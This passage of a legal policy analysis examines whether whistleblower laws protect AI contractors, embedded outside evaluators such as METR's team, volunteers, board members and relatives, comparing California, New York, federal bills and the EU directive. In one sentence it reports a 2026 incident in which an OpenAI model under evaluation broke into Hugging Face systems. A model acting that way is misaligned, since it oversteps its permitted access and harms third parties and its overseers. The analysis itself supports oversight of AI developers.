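According to the Institute's analysis, one advantage of the narrow definition is that people responsible for safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of the risks, so their reports should be better informed. This is a reasonable argument for treating Ravi differently from Dana, who might mistake an alarming demonstration for a real danger, but not from Ines, who ran the same tests and knows more about pathogens than he does. The law also guards against poor reports by requiring covered employees to have reasonable cause to believe what they disclose.

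The companies' worry about trade secrets is more plausible for contractors, because they often work for several clients, some of which may be rivals. But SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company, and it exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law. Both rules would have applied to contractors like Ines, as they do to employees like Ravi.

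Critics object both to the loss of contractors and to the limits on which employees are covered. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the law excludes many highly qualified people, including consultants, external auditors and staff whose work does not directly address critical incidents. She expects companies to exploit its vague terms in court. Gantt, a Harvard law student, quotes her list and argues that Congress should pass the AIWPA partly because it covers more people. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and backed an early draft of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower coverage threatened transparency in a barely regulated industry.

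The Institute's analysis also criticises the exclusion of contractors, noting that AI companies often hire them for long engagements and even for management. It overlaps closely with Ganz and Koch's article, so the two may not be independent opinions. Both say that the law puts the burden of reporting on an ill-defined group of employees and that state agencies need more AI expertise.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

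New York protects contractors through its general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers every industry. Since 2022 its definition of an employee has included former employees and "natural persons employed as independent contractors" who help carry out the employer's business and are not employers themselves. The statute protects reports of legal violations and of activities that the worker reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

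If Ravi, Dana and Ines all worked in New York, all three could report the pathogen danger, and none would have to predict more than 50 casualties. Ines would normally have to make a good-faith effort to alert the company before going to an agency, but not if she reasonably believed that her supervisor already knew and would not fix the problem. She could lose her protection if she hired an assistant, though, because she would then be an employer herself.

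New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law rather than add protections to the RAISE Act, the AI safety law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly committee's September analysis describes the act as protecting employees and contractors, with a $10,000 penalty for each violation, but it cites the bill's "A" version. New York's legislature passed the later "B" version, so the analysis was probably describing a section that had already been dropped. Contractors in New York lose little from the change because section 740, the existing law, covers them. California's general whistleblower statute covers only employees, so it did not protect contractors when they were removed from the state's AI bill.

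Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, mention two other state bills. Illinois HB 3506 would protect reports of "critical risks", much as the early SB 53 did. Colorado HB25-1212 would have protected reports of a substantial risk to public safety or security, even if the developer had broken no law. Bullock and Arnold say both bills protect "AI employees", but they also use that phrase for SB 53, which then covered contractors and unpaid advisers, so the phrase does not show who the Illinois and Colorado bills covered.

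| Measure | Status | Who is protected | Danger without a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | In force | Employees | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for critical-incident risk | Yes, if catastrophic |
| New York Labor Law § 740 | In force | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Relies on § 740 | Relies on § 740 |
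| Illinois HB 3506 | Introduced in 2025 | Employees; contractors uncertain | Yes, for critical risks |
| Colorado HB25-1212 | Not enacted in 2025 | Employees; contractors uncertain | Yes |

### What federal preemption could change

The federal government may limit what states can do here. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that tells the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that keep them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but an Act of Congress could override one. The draft Great American AI Act would do this by barring state laws aimed specifically at AI development for three years.

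New York's section 740 should remain in force because it applies to every employer. Even if the draft displaced the RAISE Act, Ines could still report a danger under section 740.

California's protections are more vulnerable, and the effects would go beyond SB 53's whistleblower sections. Dana uses section 1102.5 to report that the safety framework was broken, but the law violated is SB 53. If the state could no longer enforce SB 53's duties, she would probably have to report a breach of the draft's framework requirement instead. Ravi might have no such alternative if the danger involved no violation of law.

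A new AI-specific law like the Illinois or Colorado bill would face the same three-year bar. A state that wanted to protect contractors could reduce that risk by amending its general whistleblower statute, as New York did. To do this, California would have to add both independent contractors and reports of serious danger to section 1102.5.

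## Outside evaluators and unpaid advisers: how far protection should reach

Ines, the self-employed virologist, has a contract with the AI company and a fee from it. Many people who test AI models have neither. Some are employed by a separate testing organisation, and others are volunteers. In their proposed amendments to the AIWPA, Gitau and colleagues worry most about researchers whose organisation has an unpaid partnership with a developer. These researchers may learn that the developer publishes only its favourable results, designs tests that understate what a model can do, or misleads a regulator.

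### An evaluator inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes.

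Suppose Mei, a METR employee with this kind of access, believes that the developer is ignoring a dangerous flaw and tells a federal agency. She is a covered individual under the AIWPA because she is an employee, and the definition doesn't require her employer to be an AI company. METR is her employer, so it may not punish her for the report.

For a claim against Anthropic, the definition of "employer" is a bigger obstacle than the definition of a covered individual, where Gitau and colleagues locate the problem. Whether a company is an employer depends on who pays the worker, and Anthropic does not pay Mei. Like Tomas, the tester from the staffing agency, she could argue that a company counts as an employer if it pays *other* covered individuals. Her case is weaker than his because an AI company at least buys his labour through the agency. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should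 not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. This independence makes METR's findings more credible, but it also weakens its staff's claims against the company.

Even if a court accepted her argument, Mei would have to show discrimination in the terms of her employment or contract work. If the developer took away her badge and laptop, METR could move her to another project on the same salary, though she could argue that the posting was part of her job. If the developer ended METR's access altogether, METR would suffer the main loss, and it is not an "individual".

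Worse, a developer could tell an evaluation group that it will keep its access if it removes the person who made the report. If the group gives in, it is liable for retaliation, while the developer that applied the pressure may escape liability.

The bill's protection for internal reports also fits Mei badly, because it covers telling someone at "the employer of the covered individual", which for her means METR. Her natural first step is to tell the developer's safety team, who could fix the flaw, but on a strict reading the bill doesn't protect that conversation.

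The bill also does not protect METR's usual output, which is a public report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR did have the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Under the AIWPA's anti-waiver clause, a redaction agreement could not stop Mei from taking the same evidence to an agency if it supported a protected report.

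### Shorter and narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but also says the agreements fall short of the promise.

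Short, narrow access makes retaliation harder to identify. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. A company that disliked a report could retaliate without expelling anyone, by declining to renew the pilot or offering a narrower scope next time, and a court would struggle to tell this from ordinary planning.

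The agreements contain some safeguards. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes. But these arrangements are between organisations, so they would do little to protect an individual assessor if both her employer and OpenAI wanted to remove her.

### Covering people by their access

Gitau and colleagues propose basing protection on access instead of pay. Their amendment would cover anyone whom an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. It would also replace "individual" with "person", which in federal statutes normally includes organisations, so METR could bring a claim itself.

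They also propose broadening who counts as a retaliator, so that "employer" would include any entity that can influence a covered person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays her. That plainly covers a developer that cuts off Mei. It may also cover a foundation that funds METR's work under a grant agreement, which seems broader than necessary. A narrower rule covering whoever granted the access would solve Mei's problem.

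The proposal cites the False Claims Act as precedent for the change to "person". The precedent is weaker than it sounds because, although the Act lets any "person" sue on the government's behalf over fraud, its retaliation clause covers only an "employee, contractor, or agent".

The amendment also leaves access out of the list of forbidden acts. A volunteer has no employment terms, and her unpaid testing would be hard to classify as "contract work." Congress should state that ending or narrowing someone's access because of a protected report is retaliation.

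The access test gives uneven results for people further from the payroll:

- **A volunteer red-teamer** qualifies if she signs an agreement to test an unreleased model. If she tests the public version from her own account she does not, because the system is no longer non-public. Sayidali and colleagues point out that companies can suspend or sue these independent researchers, so the amendment misses some of the people they worry about.
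- **An unpaid board member** probably qualifies if he signed a confidentiality agreement. But directors often have a right to company information under corporate law, and a company could argue that it never "granted" him access under an agreement.
- **A job applicant** qualifies if she signed a nondisclosure agreement before an interviewer showed her an internal system. An applicant who heard the same facts without signing anything does not.
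- **A spouse** has no access and no agreement. Suppose the company punishes Ravi by firing his husband, who works in its sales office and has reported nothing. The amendment does not help. The husband's best argument comes from *Thompson v. North American Stainless* (2011), in which the Supreme Court let a man sue under Title VII after his employer allegedly fired him because his fiancée had complained of discrimination. A court might read the AIWPA the same way.

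The longer list in AIWI's best-practice guide, by Ganz and Koch, avoids most of these difficulties by naming the groups it covers. It includes organisations that assess or manage critical risks and their employees, board members, applicants and consultants. It also includes people who help a whistleblower, people a company mistakes for one, and close relatives and co-workers if punishing them would reasonably discourage a report. An unpaid adviser would usually qualify as a consultant, though the term "unpaid advisors", which was dropped from SB 53, was clearer.

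### The European directive

Article 4 of the EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) already protects most of these groups. It covers people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, whether paid or unpaid. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive lists employees, self-employed people, shareholders, members of management bodies, volunteers, trainees, applicants, subcontractors, suppliers and former workers. The article also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report.

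The same article extends protection to legal entities that the whistleblower owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. If an AI company cancelled a testing group's contract because one of the group's staff had reported a breach, the cancellation would count as retaliation under the directive, even though the group itself was not the whistleblower.

Since 2 August 2026, the directive has expressly covered violations of the EU's AI Act. A tester could report, for example, that a developer of one of the most powerful models had inadequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The American "substantial and specific danger" standard is better for such risks because it does not require a breach of law.

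Geography limits the directive more than its definitions do. The working relationship must fall under EU law, so the directive normally wouldn't protect a METR employee in California from retaliation. She can still use the confidential reporting channel that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that the channel accepts reports from outside the EU.

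The table assumes that each person other than the spouse makes a report within the relevant law's material scope. The EU column also assumes a working relationship under EU law.

| Person | AIWPA as introduced | With the access amendment | AIWI's list | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator whom a developer cuts off | Uncertain | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer testing an unreleased model | Unlikely | Yes, with a written agreement | Probably | Yes |
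| Unpaid board member | Unlikely | Depends on the agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Job applicant | Unlikely | Only with a written agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Spouse who reported nothing | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Yes, for work-related retaliation |

### American precedents

Congress has dealt with layers of contractors before. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues write that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the provision, objected, and in 2010 Congress extended the law to cover subsidiaries and affiliates.

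In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court went further and held that section 806 also protects employees of a public company's contractors. The two plaintiffs worked for private firms that advised or managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which had no employees of their own.

Gitau and colleagues call the concern in *Lawson* "directly analogous" to the position of AI evaluators, but the analogy holds only for claims against an evaluator's own employer. The plaintiffs sued the firms that employed them, not the funds, so the case supports a claim by Mei against METR, which the AIWPA already allows, but not one against the developer. The Court also had a stronger reason for a broad reading, because almost nobody who worked on the funds would otherwise have had protection, whereas AI developers have plenty of employees of their own.

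Three dissenting justices thought the reading had no clear limit. They gave the example of a babysitter who could sue a parent because the parent happened to work for a public company. The access amendment is less open to this objection because it requires a written agreement and a non-public system.

Gitau and colleagues' other main precedent is section 4712 of title 41, which protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. It covers reports of misuse of federal contracts and money, and of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In this section, "contractor" means a company working for the government. If Ravi's employer sells its model to a civilian agency, Ravi works for a federal contractor and may already be protected, provided he reports to one of the recipients the section lists. A parallel law covers defence and NASA contracts.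 Ines is a contractor to the AI company, so the section probably doesn't protect her unless her testing forms part of the company's work for the government. METR's staff would be covered only if METR held a federal contract, subcontract or grant.

### The federal contractor bill

The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), S. 874, now before Congress, would strengthen section 4712, and its structure suits AI evaluators better than *Lawson* does. The bill states that no federal official has authority to ask a contractor to retaliate against a whistleblower, and it provides for discipline against an official who does. A developer that asks an evaluation group to remove Mei is in much the same position as that official, so an AI law could also make the request itself unlawful.

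The bill also defines a "protected individual" to include contractors and grant recipients themselves, even state governments, which makes it a closer precedent than the False Claims Act for letting an organisation claim retaliation. It is narrower than the AIWPA for former employees because it covers only those who reported before their job ended. It would help someone like Lena but not Jonas, who resigned before reporting.

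The Senate took up S. 874 on 29 April 2026, and in May it passed a later version, S. 4631. The House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that the House bill left out contractors to the intelligence agencies.

The House debated S. 4631 on 30 November but postponed the vote after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). It passed the bill with amendments on 2 December, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026) reported. The Senate must agree to the changes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or the bill will lapse.

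### The case for wide coverage and its objections

The argument for protecting outsiders has four premises: that outsiders see serious risks, that fear of retaliation keeps some of them quiet, that legal protection reduces that fear, and that this protection has few drawbacks.

How much outsiders see depends on their access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught problems like the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the cause arose earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants access during development, but the reasoning is sound. The case for covering Mei is therefore stronger than the case for covering an applicant who saw one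 demonstration.

The evidence about fear and deterrence is thin. During the House debate, Representative Glenn Grothman said that the inspector general of the federal housing department had found that missing protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. That is close to the right question, but it is a politician's summary of a finding about a different industry. Ganz and Koch cite a figure that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This shows that tips are valuable, but it doesn't show that legal protection produces them. Koivula and Koch point to more than $6.3 billion in sanctions through the SEC's whistleblower programme, but it also pays rewards, which may explain much of its success.

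The premise that fear of retaliation keeps people silent is also weaker for evaluators than for employees. METR's job is to report what it finds, and if it lost access after a critical report, it could embarrass the developer by saying so publicly. A volunteer doesn't have that leverage, so she may need legal protection more than METR does.

The most obvious risk of protecting outside evaluators is that they could expose trade secrets. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a careless disclosure could reveal one company's methods to the other. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a law protecting public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it. It says lawmakers can address this by protecting only reports made to a designated government office that can handle the information securely. The EU's AI Office already runs such a channel, where three staff members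 receive all the reports and must get the whistleblower's consent before sharing her identity.

This answers most of the objection about leaks, but a law that protected only such reports would drop the AIWPA's protection for telling Congress or the company. Evaluators would also still face a legal risk, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act may not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch would extend immunity to every protected disclosure. Covering spouses and co-workers, by contrast, puts no more secrets at risk, since the law would shield them from punishment for somebody else's report.

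Companies also have legitimate reasons to end access, such as an evaluator breaking security rules or a project finishing. Sayidali and colleagues concede that breaking the terms of service can be fair grounds for cutting someone off. In such cases the company could use the AIWPA's defence that it would have done the same without the report. But Gitau and colleagues would also presume retaliation whenever a company takes a forbidden action within 90 days of a report. Any report made during a six-week pilot falls within 90 days of the scheduled end, so if refusing to renew counted as a forbidden action, the company would start each such dispute presumed to have retaliated. A sensible exception would cover access that ends on a date fixed before the report.

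A more serious worry is that developers may admit fewer evaluators if they risk a lawsuit each time they end an evaluator's access, since no federal law requires them to admit any. Public pledges make this less likely, but the OpenAI pilot suggests that a company can easily offer less than it promised. This favours a narrow rule against ending access in retaliation over a broad right to keep access.

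The usual remedies need the most revision. Double back pay would give a volunteer nothing, and would give Mei little if METR keeps paying her. The wait for the Labor Department can last 180 days, longer than either Apollo's four-month pilot or Transluce's six-week one. Gitau and colleagues would let evaluators go straight to court when the Labor Department process does not suit them, and would add temporary court orders while a case continues. An order restoring an evaluator's access within days would help more than damages two years later.
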